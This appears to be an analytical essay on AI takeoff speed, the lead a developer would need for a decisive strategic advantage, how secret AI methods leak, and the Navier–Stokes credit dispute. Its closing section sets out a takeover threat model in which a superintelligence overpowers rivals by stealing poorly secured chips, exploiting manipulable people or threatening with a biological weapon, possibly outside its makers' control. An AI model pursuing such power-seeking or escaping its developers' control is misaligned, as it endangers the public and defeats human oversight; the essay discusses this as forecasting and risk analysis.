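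The time and money needed for the tests would depend on whether Byrnes or Greenblatt is right. If Byrnes is right, training a human-level system costs about $13,000. A rival could then fully test 4,000 candidate methods for about $52 million, using 40,000 chips for a couple of weeks, and smaller trials would rule out many candidates for much less. So if a small group could afford to build Byrnes's system, a rival could also afford to have its AI search for it. If the early versions need $200 million each, as Greenblatt's guess implies, even a rich company could afford only a few full tests.

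A secret based on an unfashionable theory of the cortex may be less safe than it used to be, partly because an AI that has read the neuroscience literature might connect a neglected paper to machine learning. The mathematician Roman Sauer describes a similar case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He and a colleague had published a paper using an unusual trick, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick in its solutions to two largely unrelated problems. Reading the literature wouldn't reveal the secret if the key idea appears in no paper. Thousands of copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, so they don't count as thousands of independent searchers.

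If AI raised each of the 30 groups' yearly chance of finding the idea from 1% to 3%, the secret's chance of lasting one year would fall from 74% to 40%, and its chance of lasting five years from 22% to 1%.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

When two groups reach similar results at nearly the same time, it can be very hard to tell whether one learned from the other. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. By then, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems.

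*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both Buckmaster and OpenAI. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and also used Claude. They made a breakthrough on 15 August. Later they heard that news of a major result had reached OpenAI, got in touch, and learned that a team there was working on a related problem with a similar approach. When Buckmaster asked when the team had started, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt in the past few days, after information about the pair's work had reached it. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that the model hadn't looked up user data, and didn't answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster says he isn't making an accusation, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the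 Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

By OpenAI's account, its staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all six open problems, though one researcher says they didn't expect it to solve any. The agents had a proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the two approaches appear to be different.

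The dates don't settle whether the pair's private work went into the model. The Pioneer reports that the model had been in training since late August, shortly after the pair's breakthrough. But Live Science reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI, nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex in the preceding two months could have influenced the model. If so, the breakthrough can't have reached the model through its training, though drafts from earlier in the year might have. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the private work was used.

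Both sides may also have drawn on the same earlier research. An anonymous Belgian researcher's essay, *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), points out that Buckmaster credits the founding ideas to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A model that knew their work could have found a similar approach without Buckmaster's drafts, so similar methods are weak evidence of a leak. But even a small hint can save a lot of searching, so a difference between the proofs does little to rule out a leak.

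Both sides do agree that a rumour set off OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says the rumour contained no mathematics, only the news that somebody had succeeded. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can now be enough to find it, because anyone can set AI agents to look. OpenAI had its proof three weeks after Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough. A rumour about a better way to learn would be less useful, because it wouldn't come with a precisely stated problem or a quick way to check the answer. Still, it would give rivals a reason to spend millions of dollars on a search they might not otherwise start.

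Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been typing their unpublished ideas into a product of the company that later competed with them. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would forbid AI coding assistants that run on anyone else's computers. A small group without a good model of its own would have to either work more slowly or send its secret, piece by piece, to a company that might be looking for the same thing.

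## How much lead does each view of takeoff call for?

Several researchers have estimated how long takeoff would last, but few say how large a lead a developer would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. For the rest, we have to infer the required lead from their estimates of takeoff speed.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another part of Grace's reading guide, a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom then looks at how far ahead the leaders of past technology races were. His examples include bombs and space projects, and Grace's guide gives the usual gap as a few months to a few years. The best-known races of the Cold War mostly fit that range:

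| Race | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

The gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 was much weaker than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb of the American type until November 1955. The first American in space didn't reach orbit, and no American did until ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

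Even the three-week lead would outlast a takeoff of a few days, but the longest lead in the table would cover only about an eighth of a 30-year takeoff. For moderate takeoffs, the roughly seven-month gap between American and Chinese AI models would outlast a six-month takeoff but cover less than a third of a two-year one.

A lead shorter than the takeoff may still be enough if progress is rapid. Suppose a system's ability doubles every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

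2^(L/d)

A project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its follower if ability doubles every month, but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. This is why Bostrom thinks a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that being first to superintelligence isn't the same as having a decisive advantage, and that the lead may have to last for some time before it has an effect. This matters most if takeoff is fast, because the required lead is then almost entirely the time it takes to use the system. Bostrom's three categories don't measure that time.

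### Byrnes: two years at most

*Foom & Doom 1* gives two years as the upper limit on how long a brain-like method would take to reach superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run might take the system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within a week.

Byrnes explains the speed with a rough formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

Researchers who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think improvement is difficult and getting harder, but that AI researchers will add effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once somebody has the right method, so takeoff would be sharp even without extra effort. In his view, a system that could do AI research would speed up takeoff further, but most of it would be over by then.

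He also expects little or no deployment before superintelligence, perhaps not even inside the group that builds it. A cheap method wouldn't need revenue to pay for more chips, and engineers could spend their time making an early version much better instead of preparing it for customers. Safety worries might also discourage deployment. Without deployment, the discoverer would get no income from the early versions and little help from them with its research, so it would have to rely on its own people and money for up to two years.

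Byrnes doesn't say how long a lead would have to be. He expects that if superintelligence arrives within two years of a nearly useless system, an enormous number of untaken opportunities to gain power will open up at once, and somebody will take them within months. Examples include profitable trades, poorly secured chips and people who are easy to manipulate. A superintelligence may easily spot opportunities that a person or a mediocre AI can't see.

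Weaker AIs might take most of them first, but Byrnes argues that even if development went through three or five distinct stages, at least one step would be large enough for the system that took it to overpower everything before it. He doesn't show how large a step has to be, so someone who expects fifty small steps could accept the rest of his reasoning but reject his conclusion.

On his view, the required lead is probably a few months at most, and perhaps only weeks. Even that lead isn't guaranteed, because a well-prepared rival that learned the secret the day the discoverer finished its system might have its own two weeks later.

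### Christiano: many competitors

Christiano has long argued for a more gradual takeoff. He expects the world economy to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Everyone would notice, and many companies and governments would be investing heavily in AI well before the fastest growth began.

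In the comments on Grace's guide, he agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give one group a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He gives the example of a small company with 0.01% of the world's resources, which could end up with 90% if research ability suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. He thinks this is unlikely, and without a rapid change of some kind he sees little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

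In a gradual takeoff, a firm that hoards its technology will also have less money to spend than its competitors. Christiano argued to Kokotajlo in 2019 that firms sell access to what they invent and spend the proceeds on inventing more, so a firm that refuses to sell will fall behind. To own more compute than everybody else combined, it would need a large share of the world's spending, and at that size it would be more like a coalition of states. But he agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up.

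His figures allow a rough estimate of the lead that each would need. If technology doubles productivity every *d* years, a group that needs to be *A* times more productive than others must be ahead by

d × log₂A

years. Christiano's team with a billion-dollar budget needs a 10,000-fold advantage, or 13.3 doublings. That comes to 53 years of lead if productivity doubles every four years, and 13 years if it doubles every year. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output, as the United States roughly does, needs only a threefold advantage to match everybody else. That is 1.6 doublings, or about six years of lead in the slower case and 19 months in the faster one.

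These estimates are probably too low, because some of the growth would come from building more factories and chips, which rivals could also do. A company with a budget of $100 billion would need a smaller advantage, about a hundredfold, but even at the faster rate that means a lead of nearly seven years. On this view, a state differs from a firm mostly in its starting size.

### Kokotajlo: thirty years, sped up

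Kokotajlo accepted gradual takeoff for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project might still win. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo argued that on several occasions in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He reasoned that if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance that one project or AI would gain the ability to take over in such a future at 30% or more.

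He expresses military strength with Elo ratings, which chess players use. A side rated *D* points above its opponent wins with a probability of about

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point advantage therefore gives a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about that advantage over the whole world of 1910. Nobody has measured such ratings for countries, so the formula only clarifies what he means by being able to win.

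Aschenbrenner's examples support part of his claim. Aircraft improved so much in 30 years that the older ones would have stood little chance in a dogfight, and the Gulf War, his example of a similar gap, was very one-sided. His claim about ships is less convincing. He says that a single ship of each new type, including the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906, could have beaten all the older ones together. But *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, and Britain alone had dozens of older battleships. Germany had commissioned a comparable ship by 1909, so a country with good shipyards could copy even a major advance in design within about three years.

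Other cases suggest that winning battles may not be enough. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the Taliban's weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The Taliban government fell within weeks, but the Americans withdrew 20 years later and the Taliban returned to power. A German army sent back to 1910 might have run short of fuel, since industry then produced far less than its tanks and aircraft would have needed.

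Kokotajlo also cites colonial conquest, and commenters on Grace's guide discuss the best-known examples, the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. One stresses how much smallpox and other diseases helped the Spanish, and another how many local allies they had. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could find allies too. That is a fair point about how a takeover might work, but the conquests don't help much in estimating how large a lead is enough, because the Aztecs had no steel, guns or horses and so were far more than 30 years behind.

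None of the examples involves a great power that was actually 30 years ahead of its rivals. Kokotajlo acknowledges this, and recalls that Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. His evidence compares the world with its own past, which shows what a 30-year lead would be worth, but not that anyone could get one. (He later found a serious mistake in his argument about how a project could keep its lead.)

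The figure is also based on countries, which start out large. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. A leading state may need only two or three doublings. A company with a 30-year lead would have better technology than any country's military, but it would not have a military of its own.

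Dividing 30 years by 10 or 100 also assumes that factories and armed forces speed up as much as research does, which is the weak point of Aschenbrenner's comparison too. Kokotajlo also misapplies his rule. In his example, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his rule gives 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead equals 30 years of that progress only if progress is at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, so his scenario needs a speed in the upper half of his range of 10 to 100 times.

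### When AI does the AI research

Most recent forecasts of a short takeoff depend on AI automating AI research. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained the mechanism in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Once AI can do all of a lab's research, the lab can run a very large number of copies on the chips that trained it. In 2023, a few hundred people were working on a lab's best models. If the copies made software progress ten times faster, training could become 10,000 times more efficient in a year, a jump comparable to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4.

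Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In Davidson's illustration, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, which doubles its running efficiency, so the same chips can support two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, they finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. Evidence from image recognition put the real figure at just under twice as much.

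Davidson considered the need for large experiments the strongest objection, because adding researchers doesn't make a month-long experiment finish sooner. He thought researchers could get more out of each experiment by catching mistakes beforehand and stopping early when the answer was clear. Retraining would also take time, but a lab with a 10,000-fold improvement could train for one month instead of three and still get most of the benefit.

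In a draft report from the same year, he estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He also showed how his estimates would change if human-level AI needed 100,000 times less compute than he had assumed:

| Takeoff shorter than | Davidson's probability in 2023 | With 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
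| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

A discovery that made learning much more efficient would therefore tend to shorten takeoff as well as bring it forward. In Davidson's model, though, the whole field gets the efficiency gain, and he warned that several labs might be able to make a decade of progress in the same year. He did not specify how much lead would be needed.

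Later forecasts keep the same mechanism but differ on the speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what it would mean to fit a century of technological change into a decade. The century from 1925 included the development of antibiotics, jet aircraft, satellites and the atomic bomb. At ten times the usual rate of progress, Kokotajlo's 30 years would shrink to three, although Forethought's scenario covers technology in general, not just AI.

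AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the steps from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence. In the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a median of two years between these milestones, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. His median dates for the two milestones are 2032 and 2036, about four years apart, which is consistent with a two-year median because the gap between median dates can be much larger than the median gap when forecasts have long tails. The project has since added the duration of training runs to its model, which makes its takeoffs somewhat slower.

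Lifland and Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a takeoff of about one year, with China only a few months behind after stealing the leading company's weights. This is the closest the project comes to testing a particular lead. In the ending where the leader slows down to make its AI safer, its lead of a few months is barely enough, and Lifland says the writers struggled to find a realistic story in which the leader had much more time. In both endings the United States and China eventually make a deal, which suggests the writers didn't think a lead of a few months in a one-year takeoff would let one side dictate terms.

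Aschenbrenner was more confident that a short lead could be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that, if AI improves itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise expects a small lead to grow quickly once one side has automated AI research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a rival able to steal weights can keep catching up, and that states facing subjection might turn to sabotage or attack before the leader is ready.

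A lead can also shrink or grow during takeoff, so its length at the start isn't a reliable guide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing developers, therefore separates the follower's lag from its catch-up time, as scaling01 did for Chinese models. The follower starts six months behind but may need less time than that to catch up if it can learn from the leader. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop to work on safety and still stay ahead.

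### What Christiano and Kokotajlo say now

Christiano's recent statements are closer to the fast view. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), he writes that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks the six months after that could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer, and he believes the result would be superintelligence. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now sees a real risk of losing control very soon. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

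Nine years of progress in six months is 18 times the usual speed. A rival that automated its research six months after the leader would then be behind by nine years of progress at the usual speed. That is well short of Kokotajlo's 30 years, which would take 20 months at 18 times the usual speed. But if the leader only needs to reach superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins, a lead of about six months would be enough.

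Christiano presents the rapid case as a possibility, and he doesn't say that any one developer would end up ahead. The risk he describes is that people lose control of the AI. Still, the rapid case would meet part of the condition under which he agreed with Bostrom in 2014, which was that the jump in capability be both abrupt and a surprise. A surprise is less likely now that the companies themselves talk openly about automating their research.

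Takeoff may already have begun by some definitions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that its AI agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, which would be over three quarters of the total. But research also depends on experiments and on choosing the right questions, so OpenAI's models aren't necessarily improving four times as fast.

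Kokotajlo's median dates in the AXRP interview were 2029 for the automation of coding and 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. He no longer relies on one project's lead to make the transition to such AI safe. His team's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with him. No AI developer has held a lead of close to a decade, so the extra time would have to come from an agreement among the leading countries.

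### How speed helps the holder of a secret

A faster takeoff reduces the required lead, because the leader gets far ahead sooner. It also reduces the build time, since a discoverer who wants a superintelligence has to get through takeoff before having one. Rearranging the formula for the usable lead shows how both affect the secret:

secrecy time needed = required lead + build time − replication time

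Suppose a rival that has the idea can always build the system in half the time the discoverer took, and that the secret has a 60% chance of surviving each year, as in the earlier example.

| Takeoff | Build time | Replication time | Required lead | Secrecy time needed | Chance the secret lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 92% |
| Moderate | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 36% |
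| Slow | 10 years | 5 years | 6 years | 11 years | Under 1% |

The inputs are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values. Between the slow and fast cases, the required lead falls from six years to one month, and the time the rival saves by copying falls from five years to one month. The second drop would disappear if the rival took as long to build as the discoverer.

In a slow takeoff, the rest of the field may also make the secret obsolete before anyone else discovers it. If rivals become four times more efficient each year, as Amodei guesses, they would erase a 1.4-fold advantage in three months, a twofold advantage in six months and a tenfold advantage in 20 months. A tenfold advantage would therefore last through most of a two-year takeoff but only about a sixth of a ten-year one. To stay ahead for ten years, a discoverer would need either a much larger secret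 or a steady supply of new ones.

The cause of the takeoff also matters. Byrnes thinks the secret method would cause it, so only those who know the method would take off. Davidson and the AI Futures Project think automated research would cause it, and any company with good models and enough chips can automate research without the secret. If they're right, a small group might keep its secret perfectly and still lose, because the frontier companies would take off first. A frontier company with the same secret would benefit from both the method and automated research.

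The leads below are those needed for a decisive strategic advantage. Where a view includes only the length of takeoff, the estimate is usually the lead that would let the first developer finish takeoff before the second starts it. The first developer may then need more time to use the system.

| View | Length of takeoff | Required lead | Does its holder say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fast | Minutes to days | Days, plus time to use the system | No, inferred |
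| Bostrom, moderate | Months or years | Months or years, less if progress is accelerating | No, inferred |
| Bostrom, slow | Decades or centuries | Decades, longer than any gap in the Cold War races | No, inferred |
| Byrnes | 0–2 years | Weeks to a few months | No, inferred |
| Christiano, gradual | At least 4 years | About 2–6 years for a large state, 13 or more for a billion-dollar firm | No, inferred from his figures |
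| Kokotajlo, 2019 | The Industrial Revolution, 10–100 times faster | 0.3–3 years | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner | A rapid intelligence explosion | Months | Yes, as a plausible case |
| Davidson, 2023 | Median of 3 years | Up to 3 years | No, inferred |
| Forethought | A century of progress in a decade | About 3 years | No, inferred from Kokotajlo's rule |
| Lifland, 2026 | Median of 2 years | More than a few months, up to 2 years | No, inferred |
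| Christiano, 2026 | Perhaps 6 months after full automation | 6–20 months | No, inferred |

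## Does a lead shrink when the whole field speeds up?

Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but this helps a developer only if it can keep such a lead while everything around it gets 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019 he thought this was reasonably likely. A few months later he realised he had made a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

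### Hoarding ideas

Kokotajlo originally used a simple model to show that a single project could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, in reply to people who say it couldn't. In the model, several projects look for ideas. When a project finds one, it either shares it with everybody or hoards it. Each project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. In the later version of the model, a project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

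Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 more, and each of 20 rivals has hoarded 10. The rivals' hoards add up to 200 ideas, twice as many as the leader's, but no rival can use another's. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,010, so the leader progresses about 9% faster than any of them and its lead grows.

If the rivals pooled what they had kept secret, they would have 1,200 ideas and overtake the leader. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI research depends heavily on a few very able people talking face to face. He also expected that the leader could afford secrecy, since investors and parent companies had funded unprofitable AI projects for years.

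### The mistake

Kokotajlo had shown that a lead could grow when counted in ideas, but he needed it to last when counted in time. The two are related as follows:

lead in time = lead in ideas ÷ ideas the rival gains per year

If a leader is 100 ideas ahead and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival needs a year to match those ideas. If the rival gains 1,000 a year, it needs about five weeks. The lead has shrunk in time, though it is still 100 ideas.

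When the whole field speeds up, the required lead and the actual lead both get shorter, because the same number of ideas takes less time. Suppose 30 years of progress at the old pace produced 3,000 ideas. At ten times the pace, 3,000 ideas take three years, which is how Kokotajlo got from 30 years to three. But a leader that was one year ahead before the speed-up has only 100 of the 3,000 ideas it needs. Kokotajlo had shortened the required lead to account for faster progress but assumed the actual lead would stay the same length.

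How much the lead shrinks, measured in time, depends on how many of the new ideas are public. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lead doesn't shrink at all. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, its rival has 100, and both double their stock every year. After three years they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival still needs one year to reach the leader's current total. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating along a slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

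He then supposes that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which he likens to a strong wind pushing both cars. If the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 are public and 100 are its own. The rival gets the same 900 and might find 90 of its own. A leader that starts 100 ideas ahead is 110 ahead after a year. The rival can cover that gap in about six weeks, whereas a lead of 100 ideas amounted to a year before the speed-up.

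Kokotajlo concludes that a leader responsible for only a small part of the field's progress would find it very hard to stay three years ahead throughout a takeoff, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. One commenter thought this left his main claim intact, since a gradual takeoff could still give somebody a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that this was still possible but said his argument now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. The effect works more strongly against any single winner when progress is spread more widely.

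### How much of the progress is private?

The model can be extended to cases between these two. Suppose the leader keeps a constant share *s* of its new ideas secret, and the rival gets all the others but finds none of its own. Once the new ideas far outnumber the old ones, the rival has about 1 − *s* times as many ideas as the leader. If the stock of ideas doubles every *d* months, the rival is behind by

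d × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

months.

| Share the leader keeps secret | Leader's ideas compared with the rival's | Lead if ideas double every year | Lead if ideas double every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as many | 8 weeks | 5 days |
| 30% | 1.4 times as many | 6 months | 16 days |
| 50% | Twice as many | 1 year | 1 month |
| 90% | 10 times as many | 3 years 4 months | 3 months |

When the whole field speeds up, the leader is ahead by less time, but the ratio of its ideas to its rivals' stays the same. That ratio depends only on the share of ideas the leader keeps secret. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) finds a similar divide in simulations of two competing economies, where an early lead either fades as technology spreads or compounds.

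In Byrnes's scenario, the share would be high because improvements to language models would do little for a system that learns differently, and the group would take all the steps from a nearly useless system to superintelligence internally. Kokotajlo's correction would then barely change the lead, though the rest of the field could still rediscover the method or overtake the group some other way.

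The correction applies in full if the secret is one addition to a fast-moving public field. Suppose a company can train models ten times more efficiently than its rivals and also uses every public improvement. At Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain each year, rivals are 20 months behind. If the field speeds up tenfold, they are two months behind, although the company is still ten times more efficient. The lead from a thousandfold advantage would shrink from five years to six months. To keep a longer lead, the company would have to use its method to make further discoveries and keep those secret too.

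There is no good measurement of how much AI progress is private. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and, after setting aside compute and the peculiarities of each model, attributed about 30% of the remaining improvement to the developer's own know-how and the rest to shared progress. But the 30% reflects the difference between OpenAI and Meta, not the progress OpenAI made on its own. The shared portion may also include methods that several companies discovered separately and kept secret.

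Kokotajlo thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. The earlier example gives a way to check this. A company that keeps 30% of all new ideas to itself, while everybody else shares theirs, is 3,000 ideas ahead once the world has found 10,000. Those 10,000 ideas are a century of progress at the old pace, or all the progress in Forethought's scenario, in which a century of technology arrives in a decade. If one rival does 20% of the research and also keeps it secret, the company's lead over that rival grows by only 10 ideas in every 100, so getting 3,000 ahead takes three centuries' worth of progress. So 30% could be enough, but only in a very large takeoff and against rivals that keep few secrets.

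Kokotajlo also lists things that might lengthen a lead. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, a popular product brings in data, and big companies can lobby for rules that hold back competitors. Someone who keeps a discovery secret gets little of this help.

The model also assumes that everyone can use a public idea as soon as it appears, but economic history suggests otherwise. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today, although much of the technology that made Britain rich has been public for generations. The assumption is more reasonable for frontier companies, which are far better placed to use each other's published work.

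### Would leaks speed up as well?

One commenter on Kokotajlo's review pointed out that leaking and spying depend on people, who may not get faster when research does. Kokotajlo had made the same argument in 2019. Suppose a leader makes 100 secret discoveries a year and 50 of them leak. If it starts making 1,000 a year and 50 still leak, it keeps 95% of its discoveries secret instead of half. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the shrinking of leads. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise warns that human and institutional responses to AI may not speed up with AI progress.

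Kokotajlo returned to the subject in 2025, in the comments on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He argued that engineers who take apart a foreign product work at human speed, however fast its makers invent new ones, so the product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. And once AI systems do all the research, there may be no people left who know the secrets and no way to place a human spy among the researchers.

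Davidson replied that if AI makes invention a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying just as much, since copying is easier when the copier starts with clues. But Kokotajlo was thinking of rival countries without comparable AI, while Davidson was thinking of ones that could build or buy it. Davidson then estimated that during a very rapid takeoff, a six-month gap could amount to a millionfold difference in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He compared this to having 1,000 times more researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He accepted that a follower that far behind might copy too slowly to catch up during the takeoff. So copying is likely to keep pace with invention when projects are nearly level, but not once one of them is far ahead.

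Davidson also guessed that spies and hackers account for only a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling and publishing matter more. A secretive project does neither, so the argument about slow leaks is stronger for it than for an ordinary company. But that argument was about a large collection of ideas. If the secret is a single short method, a faster takeoff helps protect it only by leaving fewer months in which it could leak.

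A rival that depends on learning from the leader also has trouble covering the last part of the gap. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*,

follower's speed = its own research + δ × the gap

where δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress this way. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six. Halving δ lengthens the 12 months to 14.9. These numbers rest on forecasters' judgements about the lag and the catch-up time, not on measurements. Still, they bring out a difference that Kokotajlo's model hides. A leader can do nothing about ideas that come from the rest of the field, but it can slow a rival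 that relies on its own.

### Does the time matter, or the ideas?

Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said that it might, and that he would like to see evidence that fewer years have been needed as the number of ideas per year has risen. The suggestion is good, and it simplifies the argument, because the leader in the example then needs to be 3,000 ideas ahead at any speed. But Kokotajlo's original conclusion still doesn't follow, because the leader has to find the other 2,900 ideas and keep them from its rivals.

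The length of a lead in calendar time still matters for anything that doesn't speed up with research, such as building factories or persuading a government to act. A developer with a one-year lead can do the six months of control work that Bostrom imagines and stay ahead, but not if its lead has shrunk to five weeks. A faster field therefore makes it especially hard for a leader to use its lead to be careful, unless AI speeds up the safety work too.

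The last objection is that ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo believes they do, but thinks this probably doesn't contradict his model. If every project hoards its ideas and has the same resources, the follower faces the same difficulties as the leader, but later, so the lead in time stays the same. The lead in ideas can shrink, because the leader reaches the hard ones first and slows down. If chips become cheaper in the meantime, the follower works on the hard ideas with more compute than the leader had, and the lead in time shrinks too.

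The commenter who raised this expected progress to come in bursts, as projects turn to new fields where easy ideas remain. One project might then gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important ability. Kokotajlo replied that taking over the world probably requires many abilities, so the bursts might average out across projects, though he wasn't certain. His reply is less convincing for efficient general learning. If one project secretly had a method that works for almost everything, many of its abilities would improve at once.

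## What could the holder of the lead do with it?

### Ruling the world

Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to be able to overpower all its competitors, and he sees no way of preventing this. *Foom & Doom 1* uses the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain money or power that nobody has taken yet. How many of these an AI has depends on its scruples as well as its ability. Threatening people with a biological weapon, for example, is an opportunity only for someone willing to do it. A discoverer who wanted to stay within the law would have fewer ways to turn a lead into power, and would probably need a longer lead.

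Early gains would make later ones easier. An AI that steals some chips can use them to become more capable, and then go after more. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could take these opportunities first, leaving little for a dangerous one. Byrnes thinks there would be no time for this if a system went from useless to superintelligent within two years. He doesn't think a ban on secret code would help, because the ban would speed up takeoff and a small group could ignore it. An AI would need a decisive strategic advantage even to secure every data centre on Earth and then delete itself.

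In this argument the AI has the advantage, and its makers benefit only if it does what they want. Byrnes expects that it won't unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough in controlling such systems. Without that breakthrough, the discoverer could have a long enough lead and still not gain power over anyone.

Many of the opportunities Byrnes lists, such as badly secured chips and profitable trades, already exist, so a superintelligence could use them very quickly. Building new things takes longer. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Even if AI made construction ten times faster, a chip factory would take three to eight months, which could use up all of the short lead that Byrnes's view implies.

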